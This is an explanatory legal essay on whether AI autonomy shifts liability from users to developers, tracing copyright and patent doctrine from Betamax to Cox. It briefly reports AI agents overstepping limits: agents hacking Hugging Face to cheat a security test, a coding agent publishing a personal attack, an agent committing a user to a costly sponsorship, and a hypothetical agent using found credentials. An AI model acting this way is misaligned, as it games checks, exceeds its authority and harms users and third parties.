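# Does greater AI autonomy shift responsibility for harmful outputs from users to developers?

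## Who can be held responsible when an AI system causes harm?

Courts use liability law to decide who must pay or be punished when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone or breaks a legal rule. Judges and legislatures made most of these rules before AI existed, for people who act through other people and for companies that sell tools. Under the rules for tools, a person who misuses a photocopier or video recorder is normally liable for the misuse, and the manufacturer is not. These rules fit an AI system fairly well when it carries out an instruction to the letter, but less well when the user only states a goal and the system works out the rest. Whether responsibility then shifts from the user to the company that built the system depends on which legal rule the injured person invokes and on what counts as a shift.

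*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, points out that AI systems have no legal personality. Nobody can sue or prosecute them, so every claim about AI harm must be brought against a person or company behind the system.

### The parties and the harm

The developer is the company that trains an AI model and releases it or offers it as a service. A deployer is a business that builds the model into its own product or operations. The user is the person or firm that gives the system its instructions. An injured third party often has no contract with the others and may not know that an AI system was involved. One company can fill several of these roles, as when a developer runs its own system.

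Real supply chains are longer, and the Law Commission also includes the firm that prepares the training data, the firm that adapts a general model to a special task, and the seller. Its example is a healthcare provider that uses an AI diagnostic system. The provider can stop using the system at any moment but may have had little control over its design. The company that prepared the data has no contact with patients but may have greatly influenced how the system behaves. Different parties therefore control the system's use and its design, and the law of negligence gives weight to both kinds of control.

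A harmful output is content or an action, produced by an AI system, that injures someone or breaks a legal rule. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, gives an example of each. MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to advise small businesses, produced answers according to which employers could lawfully take a cut of workers' tips or fire people for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, in an attempt to cheat on a security test, gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source platform for AI models. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account.)

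Some incidents involve both content and action. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) recounts a software maintainer's report that an autonomous coding agent wrote a personal attack and published it after its code was rejected. The text of the attack is content, while publishing it is an action. A person can often read content and decide what to do with it, but an action may be complete before anyone reviews it.

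### What autonomy means

Every task has a goal, a method for reaching it and a series of steps. The more of these an AI system decides without a person, the more autonomous it is.

| | Who sets the goal | Who picks the means | Who decides each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video recorder | The user | The user, who selects the program and the time | Nobody: the machine runs a fixed sequence |
| Chatbot | The user | The system, as far as the content of its answer goes | The user, who sees each answer before acting on it |
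| AI agent | The user | The system | The system, except where it must stop for approval |

The leading American case involved Sony's Betamax recorder. As the U.S. Supreme Court recalled in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), its owner could lawfully record a television program to watch later or unlawfully copy programs to sell. The owner alone decided which to do.

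Chatbots and image generators determine some details of the output that the user leaves open. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, observe that nobody can predict the exact picture an image generator will produce from a prompt, though everyone can predict that it will produce a picture. An agent also determines what steps to take. In Yao's example, an agent asked to book the cheapest flight to a conference may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the purchase with no further human input. Some agents also delegate work. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes commercial programming tools in which a single instruction starts teams of sub-agents that act without waiting for the user's confirmation.

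Lawyers sometimes use "autonomous" to mean that a system is unpredictable, rather than that someone has delegated decisions to it. The law firm CMS reports in *UKJT consultation* that a draft statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". The Taskforce was referring to unpredictable output, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user. Unpredictability and delegation often occur together, but arguments from delegation concern who made the harmful choice, while arguments from unpredictability concern who could have foreseen it.

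An AI agent's autonomy is partly a matter of choice, not just a by-product of better technology. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". They set five levels according to the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level, observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, includes the same five roles. By this definition, a crude agent that runs calculations in the background all day has much more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. This matters for liability because somebody chose the level. Often the developer or deployer did so by leaving out an approval step, and sometimes the user did so by switching approvals off.

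### A shop owner and her agent

Suppose a woman who sells lamps online needs product pictures. She subscribes to an AI agent that can browse the web, save files and edit her site. A software company, the deployer, built the agent on a developer's model.

In Case A (the instructed act), she tells the agent to copy a named photographer's picture of one of the lamps, and it does. In Case B (the chosen means), she asks for free pictures that will sell, and the agent copies copyrighted ones. In Case C (the departure), the agent finds someone's login details while looking for pictures and uses them to enter a closed picture library.

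She uses the same product in all three cases, but how much it decides for itself differs. In Case A she chooses both the goal and the unlawful means, and the agent does little more than carry out her instructions. In Case B she chooses a lawful goal, and the system chooses the protected pictures. Case C adds an intrusion that her request did not mention. Autonomy is better judged separately for each harmful step than once for the whole product, and Yao recommends that courts do this.

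The border between Case B and Case C is open to dispute. Yao would ask whether a chain of ordinary means and ends connects the user's goal to the harmful step. Breaking into a picture library is a way of getting pictures, so on that test Case C might be only a worse version of Case B. The reason to keep them apart is that a user who asks for pictures has asked for some kind of copying, but has not asked anyone to use a stranger's password. In a real incident close to this border, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000).

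### The routes to liability

An injured photographer or picture library has several kinds of claim to choose from, and the defendant's position can look quite different under each.

Direct liability is liability for one's own wrongful act. Under the US Copyright Act, anyone who violates one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy, is an infringer. Innocent intent is not a defense, but willful infringement can raise statutory damages to $150,000 per work. *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for practicing lawyers, explains that a crime, by contrast, usually requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge.

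Secondary liability is liability for someone else's wrongful act. One form of it in copyright and patent law is contributory infringement, which depends on the defendant's intent. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cox* that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its customers to infringe. The copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced (actively encouraged) the infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. The second condition reflects the staple-article rule, which protects sellers of products with substantial lawful uses. A developer whose model mostly writes business letters and occasionally copies a photograph can therefore reply that the model has substantial lawful uses.

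Vicarious liability, the other form of secondary liability, depends on the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer. An employer may have to pay for a collision that an employee causes while driving on company business, however careful the employer was. In copyright law, the defendant must profit directly from the infringement and have the right and ability to supervise the infringer. CALI's *Indirect Infringement*, a chapter of a copyright casebook, gives the example of a department store whose concessionaire sold counterfeit goods. The store's owner knew nothing about it, so it was not liable for contributory infringement, but it was still vicariously liable. The doctrine is difficult to apply to AI because it requires a wrongdoer for whom the defendant can answer, and an AI agent without legal personality may not qualify. Whether a court may still attribute the agent's acts to the person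 who started it is a separate question.

A person who aids and abets takes part in another's wrong. Justice Sotomayor, in a separate opinion in *Cox*, took the test from an earlier case about terrorist content on social media. The defendant must "consciously and culpably" participate in the wrongful act so as to help it succeed. She gives the example of someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. A court could find that the giver intended to aid the shooting even if the giver did not want it to happen. The majority in *Cox* declined to make aiding and abetting a ground for contributory copyright liability, but it still applies to many other wrongs, including crimes.

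Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what a plaintiff must ordinarily prove: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty and breached it, the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognizes, and the breach caused that injury in a reasonably foreseeable way. A developer can be negligent in releasing an agent without adequate safeguards even if neither the user nor anyone else did anything wrong, which makes negligence an attractive claim in Case C. However, courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses than for personal injury or property damage, and a photographer's lost license fee looks like a purely economic loss.

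In a product liability claim, the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that the seller was careless. One reason for the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a business is often better able than an individual consumer to bear the loss or insure against it. For an AI agent, the dispute would mostly be about design, such as whether the product should have been able to use login details it happened to find.

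### Why a shift need not be a transfer

Holding a developer liable does not by itself relieve the user, because each ground of liability has its own conditions and a court checks them against each defendant separately. If a landlord leaves a staircase unlit and a tenant leaves a box on it, a visitor who falls may have a good claim against both. *Operational Agency* applies the same reasoning to copyright. Evidence about a developer's design might help prove inducement, while evidence of what an expert user knew might help prove that user's own contributory liability. *Cox*, decided a month later, has made knowledge a much weaker basis for such a claim, but one infringement can still make two parties liable on different grounds.

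Compensation is limited, since a photographer who has lost $5,000 cannot collect that loss twice. Under joint and several liability, she may claim the whole sum from either defendant and let the two of them work out how to divide it. Under comparative fault, the court divides the blame into shares, and one party can gain at another's expense, especially in the American states that, as the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* notes, have limited or abolished joint and several liability. If each defendant pays only its own share, adding a developer to the lawsuit can reduce what the user owes, but it can also leave the photographer without full compensation if the developer cannot pay.

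A "shift" in responsibility from user to developer could mean several things. In Case B, the shop owner could remain liable for the copying while the developer also becomes liable for a careless design, giving the photographer a second party to sue. In Case C, the developer might become liable instead of the user. Yao argues for that result where an agent has truly abandoned the user's plan. The user might also stop being liable without anyone else becoming liable.

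The Law Commission calls this last outcome a liability gap and illustrates it with a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Such an injury was foreseeable, since the robot and child share a home. But if the makers tested the robot thoroughly and took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty, so a negligence claim fails. The Commission does not treat every such gap as a flaw, because humans also cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable.

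Greater autonomy may also leave responsibility unchanged. Just Security recounts that after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) summarizes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement, which takes a comparable view of private law. Under that view, businesses cannot escape responsibility merely because a chatbot produced the false information, and developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain.

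A California law, AB 316, rules out one possible defense. People and companies that build, alter or use an AI system cannot escape liability there merely by arguing that it acted autonomously. That defense could have left gaps in responsibility. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim, and the defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care.

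## Why is the maker of a dual-use product not liable for its misuse?

American judges developed the staple-article rule for dual-use products, which have both lawful and unlawful uses. The cases involved liquor, a silent film, a can of ink and a video recorder. Congress wrote the patent version of the rule into a statute in 1952.

### Knowing about a wrong and encouraging it

In the liquor case, *Graves v. Johnson* (1901), Massachusetts dealers sued a customer for the unpaid price of goods that he meant to resell illegally in Maine. The dealers won, although their agent had guessed the plan and they did not care what the customer did with the goods. Holmes wrote that a seller's correct guess about the buyer's intentions does not make an otherwise lawful sale unlawful. "Of course the defendant was free to change his mind," he noted. The same court had earlier ruled against the dealers, on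 a finding that they sold the liquor with a view to the illegal resale. Holmes added that the rule might depend on how serious the expected harm was, so a dealer who guessed that a customer was planning a murder might lose.

Ten years later Holmes was on the U.S. Supreme Court and brought this reasoning into copyright law in *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911). Kalem had filmed scenes from the novel *Ben Hur* and sold the films to middlemen, who arranged public showings. Those showings infringed the author's exclusive right to dramatize the book, but Kalem argued that it had merely sold some films. Holmes accepted that the sale of an ordinary article can raise "nice questions" about when a seller becomes an accomplice. Citing the liquor case, he said that "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of the buyer's plans was not enough. But the Court held Kalem liable because it had advertised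 its films as a *Ben Hur* spectacle and made them chiefly for that use.

The remark about indifferent sellers therefore did not decide the case, and Kalem's films also had lawful uses. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, quotes the lower court, which agreed that people could show the films for private amusement but said this only meant that the plaintiffs had to prove that Kalem promoted the unlawful use. At this stage, a product's lawful uses added to what the plaintiff had to prove but were not yet a defense.

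The ink seller also lost in *Henry v. A. B. Dick Company* (1912). The A. B. Dick Company sold its patented mimeograph, a stencil-duplicating machine, with a notice that buyers could use it only with the company's own paper, ink and other supplies. Sidney Henry sold a can of unpatented ink to one buyer, Christina Skou, knowing about the notice and expecting her to use the ink in the machine. The Court held him liable for contributory infringement by four votes to three. Justice Lurton reasoned that Henry could be liable only if Skou's own use of the ink would infringe the patent, and concluded that it would because she had accepted the machine on the company's terms.

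Lurton also considered sellers who know less than Henry did. A seller who merely supposes that the buyer will infringe is not liable, but if an article is fit only for infringement, a court may presume that the seller intended infringement. Lurton rejected a rule that would make the sale alone enough when the article also has lawful uses: "Such a rule would block the wheels of commerce." Ink has many uses, but Henry lost because, in the Court's view, he sold this can to this buyer for the purpose of infringement.

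Five years later, in *Motion Picture Patents v. Universal Film* (1917), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled the decision. It held that a patent owner cannot use a notice on a machine to extend the patent to supplies that are not part of the invention. Under that rule, Skou had not infringed the patent, so Henry could not have contributed to infringement. Lurton's remark about articles with lawful uses did not depend on the notice, and later courts kept quoting it. Crouch's *The Legacy of A.B. Dick and Motion Picture Patents* treats the 1917 reversal as the start of an era largely hostile to patent monopolies. The Betamax decision reflects the same concern about monopoly.

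### The patent statute

Congress codified contributory patent infringement in section 271(c) of Title 35 of the U.S. Code. In its current wording a defendant is liable if all of these conditions hold:

1. The defendant sells an item in the United States, offers it for sale there or imports it.
2. The item is a component of a patented product, or a material or apparatus for use in a patented process.
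3. The item is a material part of the invention.
4. The defendant knows that the item is especially made or adapted for use in infringing that patent.
5. The item is not "a staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use."

A company that knowingly sells a cartridge designed to fit only someone else's patented printer could meet all five requirements. A company that sells ordinary ink fails at least the last two, even if it is sure that some customers will use the ink in infringing machines.

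The neighboring section 271(b) makes anyone who "actively induces" infringement liable, with no exception for staple articles, so the ink company would lose its protection if it taught customers how to infringe. The Copyright Act has no equivalent of either provision. When film studios sued the maker of a home video recorder, the courts had to decide whether to borrow the staple-article exception from patent law.

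### The Betamax case

Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony in 1976 because owners of its Betamax recorder were taping the studios' television programs. The studios sought no relief against the owners, not even William Griffiths, who was nominally a defendant but was a client of their law firm. They wanted damages from Sony, its profits, and an order that would either stop sales of the machine or require a version that could not record copyrighted broadcasts.

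In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Sony by five votes to four, after the trial court had ruled for Sony and the appeals court for the studios. Ochoa recounts that the justices first voted 5-4 for the studios and that Justice Blackmun was to write the opinion. Justice O'Connor had second thoughts, the Court heard the case again, and her changed vote gave Justice Stevens a majority. By then the recorder was also much harder to ban. Americans owned about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial, and sales had reached about 10 million by the time the case came before the Court.

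The studios relied on *Kalem* to argue that Sony had supplied and advertised the means of infringement. Stevens answered that the Kalem company had done more than provide the means, because it "supplied the work itself" on film. Sony sold an empty machine, and the programs came from the studios' own broadcasts. He instead adopted the staple-article rule from patent law, citing its "historic kinship" with copyright.

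The Court found two lawful uses, both forms of time-shifting, which means recording a program to watch once at a later time. In the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners used their recorders for time-shifting at least half the time.

One lawful use was time-shifting with the copyright owner's permission. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not object to home taping. An educational station in Los Angeles published a guide to the taping policies for its 107 programs, 62 of which allowed at least some taping. Fred Rogers, whose children's program reached more than three million families a day, said that recording it was a real service to families. The two studios together owned well below 10% of television programming, so a ruling for them would also have affected many programs they did not own.

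The other was time-shifting without permission, which the Court held to be fair use, a limited freedom to copy without the owner's consent. Stevens thought it mattered that viewers copied at home, for no profit, programs that the studios had invited them to watch free of charge. To challenge such noncommercial copying, the copyright owner had to show some meaningful likelihood of harm. The studios' experts had conceded that time-shifting would do "not a great deal of harm" if viewers didn't build up a library of tapes.

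Stevens then stated the test for a seller's liability in three ways within a few lines. The seller is not liable if the product is "widely used for legitimate, unobjectionable purposes", if it is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", or if it is capable of "commercially significant noninfringing uses". Ochoa points out that none of these versions exactly matches the patent statute.

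The differences between these tests matter for a product that most buyers misuse. Suppose nine in ten buyers use a device to infringe, although it would also work well for a lawful purpose that few people have tried. The device would probably fail a test that requires wide lawful use but pass one that requires only the capability for it. If the lawful use must be commercially significant, the result depends on how large a market that use could support. The Court did not say how large the market must be, since time-shifting met every version of the test. In *Cox*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted "substantial" and "commercially significant" side by side, as if either were enough, and asked only what the service was capable of.

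Under Blackmun's dissent, liability would have depended on how people actually used the product. If a significant portion of the use was lawful, the maker would not be liable, but if virtually all of it infringed, the maker could be. He wanted the case sent back so that the trial court could determine what share of Betamax recording was unlawful. His test ties liability to actual harm, but a manufacturer launching a product cannot know what share of its use will be unlawful, and that share may change as buyers find new uses.

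### The reasoning taken apart

At least five premises support the result. The judges stated some more clearly than others, and the rule does not depend equally on all of them.

**The product has real lawful uses.** Lurton's remark, section 271(c) and all three of Stevens's formulas include this premise. Blackmun accepted it too, because he did not want makers of typewriters and cameras to be liable for every misuse. The rule depends on it, because if a device is good only for infringement, the public loses nothing when it disappears, and its seller cannot plausibly claim to be indifferent to what buyers do.

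**Liability would extend the right-holder's monopoly into other markets.** Stevens argued that a film's copyright gives a studio control over copies of the film. If Sony were liable whenever someone taped that film, it would need the studio's permission to sell recorders, and the studio would control a product it had not invented. The studios suggested a court-ordered royalty as a compromise, but Stevens thought this showed only that they were willing to license a monopoly they did not have. Liability would also harm broadcasters who welcomed taping. He concluded that a copyright owner cannot win such a case unless the relief affects only its own programs or the owner represents virtually all the copyright owners concerned.

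Blackmun replied that this confuses liability with the choice of remedy, and his objection has force. A court could hold Sony liable and still allow sales in return for a royalty, or Sony might build a recorder that let broadcasters jam the taping of particular programs.

A weaker version of the rule could survive without the monopoly premise. Nobody held a monopoly in the liquor case, and the dealers still won, although Holmes left room for a stricter approach to more serious harms. Concern about monopoly helps explain why patent and copyright law protect the seller so firmly, even when a lot of infringement follows. That concern matters much less outside those fields, because a person who sues a manufacturer over a physical injury is not trying to extend a copyright to cover a product.

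**A court cannot infer intent from a sale alone.** Holmes and Lurton both said this in substance. Stevens wrote in terms of knowledge, finding no precedent in copyright law for holding a seller liable because it should have known that customers might copy illegally. Ochoa notes that in *Grokster*, a 2005 file-sharing case, the Court reinterpreted *Sony* as a decision about intent. *Cox* adopts the same reading.

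On that reading, the rule could hardly work without this premise. A product's lawful uses matter because they give the seller an innocent reason for selling it. If knowing that some buyers will misuse a product were enough to prove intent, every maker of photocopiers would be liable. The rule limits only what a court can infer from the sale itself, so a plaintiff can still use advertisements like Kalem's as evidence of intent.

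**The seller has no control after the sale.** Stevens also wrote that Sony's only contact with Betamax users came "at the moment of sale". He contrasted Sony with dance-hall owners, whom courts had held liable when the bands they hired played copyrighted music, and with the department store whose concessionaire sold counterfeit records. Those defendants could police what happened on their premises. Blackmun thought the contrast "to some extent fictional", because a dance-hall owner remained liable even after telling the band not to play protected songs.

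The most disputed of the five points is whether the rule needs this premise. In a law-journal note on generative AI, Anderson argues that the rule may protect developers only if they have no ongoing relationship with their users. He acknowledges the awkward consequence that a developer may expose itself to liability by staying in touch with users to improve its system. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, instead reads *Cox* as giving the same protection to internet services whose continuing relationship with customers could, in theory, let them monitor and control misuse.

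Lyons has the stronger argument on contributory infringement, because Section 271(c) does not require control and the Court based its decision in *Cox* on intent. But the Court also described internet providers as unable to "directly control how their Internet services are used", so it has not yet ruled on a supplier that plainly has that control. Control also remains part of the test for vicarious liability, which the Court did not decide in *Cox*. The Court still partly mixed the two doctrines in *Sony*, where Stevens often wrote "vicarious" when discussing what lawyers would now call contributory liability.

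**An independent person chooses the wrongful use.** Holmes came close to stating this when he observed that the liquor buyer could change his mind. In *Sony*, Stevens noted that the company's employees took no part in the taping and that its advertisements had not influenced the copies in evidence, but he never said that the viewer's free choice relieved Sony of responsibility. Commentators make the moral argument more openly. Lyons, for example, writes that liability should generally rest with the party directly responsible for the harm, not with intermediaries whose services people used in unintended ways.

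The staple-article rule could still apply when it is doubtful how freely a particular buyer chose, since section 271(c) doesn't require a free choice. But the rule applies only if someone other than the maker commits the infringement. If the maker itself infringes, the claim is for direct liability, and the product's other uses are no defense. Stevens made a related point about the sports leagues and Fred Rogers. Their consent to taping helped Sony as a seller of equipment, but it would have been "wholly irrelevant" if the studios had been suing someone for directly copying their programs.

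### A product that interprets instructions

An AI agent has lawful uses under any wording of the *Sony* test, and greater autonomy tends to add more. The shop owner's agent can edit product descriptions, compare suppliers and answer customers. The concern about monopoly also applies, because a photographer who could stop the sale of a general-purpose agent would gain power over all that other work. The argument is weaker if the demand is only to block copies of one photographer's pictures, because a service that can do this need not be withdrawn from everyone else. Stevens also left room for relief that affects only the plaintiff's own works.

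The point about intent also applies to AI, since offering a general-purpose system to the public does not by itself show a purpose to infringe. But a developer that keeps operating the system usually leaves more evidence of its intentions, such as its decisions about which requests to refuse, than a shop that sells a recorder.

Sony could not stop a customer from recording once it had sold the video recorder, but a developer that hosts its own model keeps some control over its use. Anderson explains that most of OpenAI's language models run in a data center and not on the user's own device. Developers that host their models this way can block or alter a prompt, review an output before the user receives it, and close the accounts of repeat infringers. A developer that releases a model for people to download and run on their own machines is closer to Sony's position, because it may have no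 further contact with them.

Another difference is that an image generator may produce a close copy of a protected picture that the user never had, whereas the Betamax contained no films and its owner had to find a broadcast to record. In that respect the generator resembles Kalem's films more than Sony's recorder, although Kalem chose *Ben Hur* deliberately and advertised it.

The premise of independent choice holds in Case A, where the shop owner picked the work and decided to copy it, much as a Betamax owner picked a program and recorded it. In Case B, the agent picked the protected pictures. Copyright law may still treat the shop owner as the infringer, but the developer can no longer say that a customer knowingly chose to copy the pictures.

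## When does a supplier become liable for another person's wrongdoing?

A supplier that sets out to help people break the law can be liable even if its product has lawful uses. Those uses protect the supplier only when the case against it rests on the sale itself and on what the supplier knew about its customers. The U.S. Supreme Court developed the modern test in a dispute over file-sharing software, and in 2026 made it harder for plaintiffs to meet.

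### Grokster and the evidence of purpose

Napster, a service for swapping music files, kept a central index of the files and had to shut down when it could not comply with a court order to police that index. Two would-be successors, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away programs that worked without a central index. Ochoa explains that an order to stop running the software would have been useless because the companies could not control copies they had already distributed.

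Film studios and record companies sued both. According to the decision, as published on FindLaw, their statistician found that nearly 90% of the files available on Grokster's network were copyrighted, and the defendants conceded that most downloads infringed. But the defendants could not see which files people were copying, and people could also use the software to share Shakespeare or songs that bands gave away. The appeals court thought these facts protected the defendants under *Sony*, the Betamax decision.

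In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Souter wrote that *Sony* only stops a court from presuming intent from the design or distribution of a product with substantial lawful uses, so a court may still consider other evidence of intent. A distributor is therefore liable for the resulting infringements if clear statements or other affirmative steps show that it distributed a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright." The Court identified three kinds of evidence that pointed to such a purpose and sent the case back to the lower court.

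StreamCast and Grokster both tried to attract Napster's users. StreamCast told potential advertisers it was "similar to what Napster was" and drafted an advertisement asking Napster's users what they would do to get around its planned fee. Its chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that would bring publicity. Grokster arranged for web searches for "Napster" to lead people to its own site.

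The Court also noted that neither company had tried to develop filters or other ways to reduce infringement. StreamCast had turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and had blocked the internet addresses of those it suspected of monitoring its network. Finally, both companies made their money from advertising, so their income grew with use of the software, and most of that use was infringing.

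In footnote 12, the Court added that without other evidence of intent, a court could not find a supplier liable "merely based on a failure to take affirmative steps to prevent infringement", as long as the product had substantial lawful uses. The advertising income would not have been enough by itself either. Missing filters and a suspicious business model can only strengthen a case that already has other evidence of intent, such as StreamCast's advertisements.

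Ordinary customer service does not count as encouragement, so a distributor may offer technical support and updates without becoming liable, even if it knows that some customers infringe. Grokster and StreamCast went further by helping users who asked how to find and play copyrighted works. A message can be evidence even if no customer saw it. The record did not show whether StreamCast had published its draft advertisements, but they were still evidence of what the company wanted. A supplier's internal e-mails may therefore be more useful to a plaintiff than its public marketing.

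The Court did not decide how much lawful use a product needs for *Sony* to protect it. Justice Ginsburg and two colleagues doubted that the software had substantial lawful uses, because the evidence for them was mostly anecdotal. Justice Breyer and two others thought that it did, and that *Sony* protects any product with a plausible prospect of such uses. Breyer worried that a stricter test would leave inventors guessing how a court might later judge their market forecasts. The other three justices took no side.

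### Knowledge and willful blindness

A company can hardly intend an infringement it doesn't know about, which gives some companies a reason not to find out. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, tried something like this. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment* recounts that Sunbeam, a competitor of the fryer maker SEB, asked Pentalpha to supply deep fryers. Pentalpha bought one of SEB's fryers and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then got an opinion from an American patent attorney that it had the right to use the design, without telling the attorney about the copying.

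SEB sued under section 271(b), the patent statute's rule on active inducement. Rantanen (2011), in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.*, reports that the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one for SEB (Global-Tech was Pentalpha's parent company). The Court held that an inducer must know that the conduct it encourages infringes a patent, but that willful blindness can substitute for knowledge. A defendant is willfully blind if it believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court rejected the lower court's looser standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk. Recklessness and negligence are not enough either.

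The doctrine of willful blindness comes from criminal law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* describes the decision as the Court's first use of it in a civil patent case. A supplier that never examines what its customers do is not willfully blind, because it has neither formed the required belief nor deliberately avoided learning the truth. Willful blindness substitutes only for knowledge, so the plaintiff must still show that the supplier encouraged the infringement.

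### Cox and the customer who keeps infringing

Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record companies sent 163,148 notices to Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Each notice identified a connection that someone had apparently used to share music illegally. Cox says it warned a subscriber after the second notice, temporarily cut off service after further notices, and considered ending it permanently after 13.

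In that period Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The record companies also cited messages in which employees said they were frustrated with the notices and reluctant to lose paying customers. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

A jury found Cox liable for willfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 per work. The appeals court threw out the finding of vicarious liability because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and so did not profit directly from infringement. It ordered a new assessment of damages but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, relying on a test that, as Ochoa recounts, appeals courts had used for over 50 years. Under that test, a defendant was liable if it knew of the infringing activity and materially contributed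 to it. Cox knew that particular accounts kept infringing and did not disconnect them.

On March 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and six joined Justice Thomas's opinion. The opinion requires proof that the supplier intended its service to be used to infringe. Knowing about infringement and continuing to provide service is no longer enough. Intent can now be proved only by showing that the supplier induced infringement or that its service was "tailored" to infringement, meaning it had no substantial lawful uses. Neither applied to Cox, which had discouraged infringement and sold internet access, a service with many lawful uses.

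Thomas gave two main reasons. First, the Copyright Act does not mention secondary liability, although Congress usually creates such liability expressly, so the Court was unwilling to extend it beyond its own precedents. Second, those precedents had already rejected liability based on knowledge alone, for which he cited *Kalem*, *Sony* and footnote 12 of *Grokster*. But the Court took the footnote further in *Cox* than it had in *Grokster*. Grokster and StreamCast had failed to build filters for a network whose individual transfers they could not see, while Cox had failed to disconnect accounts that others had repeatedly reported to it.

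The record companies also relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which shields internet providers from some claims if they have a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. They argued that Congress would have had no reason to offer that shield if providers that kept serving infringers faced no liability. Thomas answered that the statute creates defenses and imposes no liability of its own. The statute also provides that a provider's failure to qualify for the shield must not count against its argument that its conduct is lawful.

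### Does the ruling depend on lack of control?

A company that can read and refuse a request has far more control than Cox did. A future plaintiff may therefore cite the Court's remark that internet providers lack direct control to argue that the ruling does not protect such a company.

The opinion gives that argument little support. The remark appears in the description of the facts, and Thomas did not mention control when he stated or applied the test. Cox could disconnect any subscriber, which is a blunt form of control, and the Court held that failing to use it against infringers did not create liability. *Grokster* also suggests that control is irrelevant, because its defendants could be liable even though they had no control over the software after distributing it.

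Ochoa makes the best opposing argument. He notes that Sony sold a recorder and had no further involvement with the buyer, while a service provider has a continuing relationship in which it may learn that a specific customer intends to infringe. He thinks the majority did not seriously address that difference. A lower court might use the difference to limit *Cox* to companies that supply just a connection, but it would have to reconcile that reading with the Court's statement that a plaintiff can show intent "only" in the two ways the Court listed.

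Control may still be evidence of intent. If a company reviews every request and knowingly approves the unlawful ones because they bring in customers, a jury could more easily believe that it wanted the infringement. Even then, the plaintiff would have to show that the company did something to encourage the infringement. Ten weeks after *Cox*, the Court explained what kind of act qualifies.

### What counts as an active step

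Amarin sells Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug with two approved uses. The first is treating very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, a use for which Amarin no longer has a valid patent. The second, which is patented, is reducing the risk of heart disease in certain patients who also take statins. According to Marquette Law School's *The Skinny-Label Case*, the patented use accounted for more than 75% of Vascepa's sales by the time of the dispute.

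Hikma sold a generic version of Amarin's drug with a "skinny label", which listed only the unpatented use. Federal law allows this so that a patent on one use does not keep cheaper versions of a drug off the market for other uses. But every state permits or requires pharmacists to substitute generics for brand-name drugs, so generic makers surely know that some patients will take their drugs for a patented use. Amarin sued Hikma for inducing doctors to infringe its patents.

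The plaintiff in such a case must establish three elements, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Hikma Pharmaceuticals USA Inc. v. Amarin Pharma, Inc* (2026):

1. Someone else directly infringed the patent.
2. The defendant knew that the acts it induced were infringing.
3. The defendant took active steps to encourage them.

Only the active steps were in dispute. Amarin pointed out that Hikma's press releases called the product "generic Vascepa" and quoted sales figures covering both uses. The appeals court let the case proceed because a doctor could plausibly read Hikma's statements as encouragement to prescribe the drug for either use.

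Justice Jackson, writing for a unanimous Court, held that this was the wrong test. A statement counts as an active step when it is designed to encourage infringement, not merely when it could have that effect. Drug companies routinely describe a generic as equivalent to the brand, and Hikma had addressed its press releases to investors. Jackson also rejected Hikma's proposal that encouragement must be express. A suggestive program name, such as StreamCast's OpenNap, can be enough if the message is clear to its audience.

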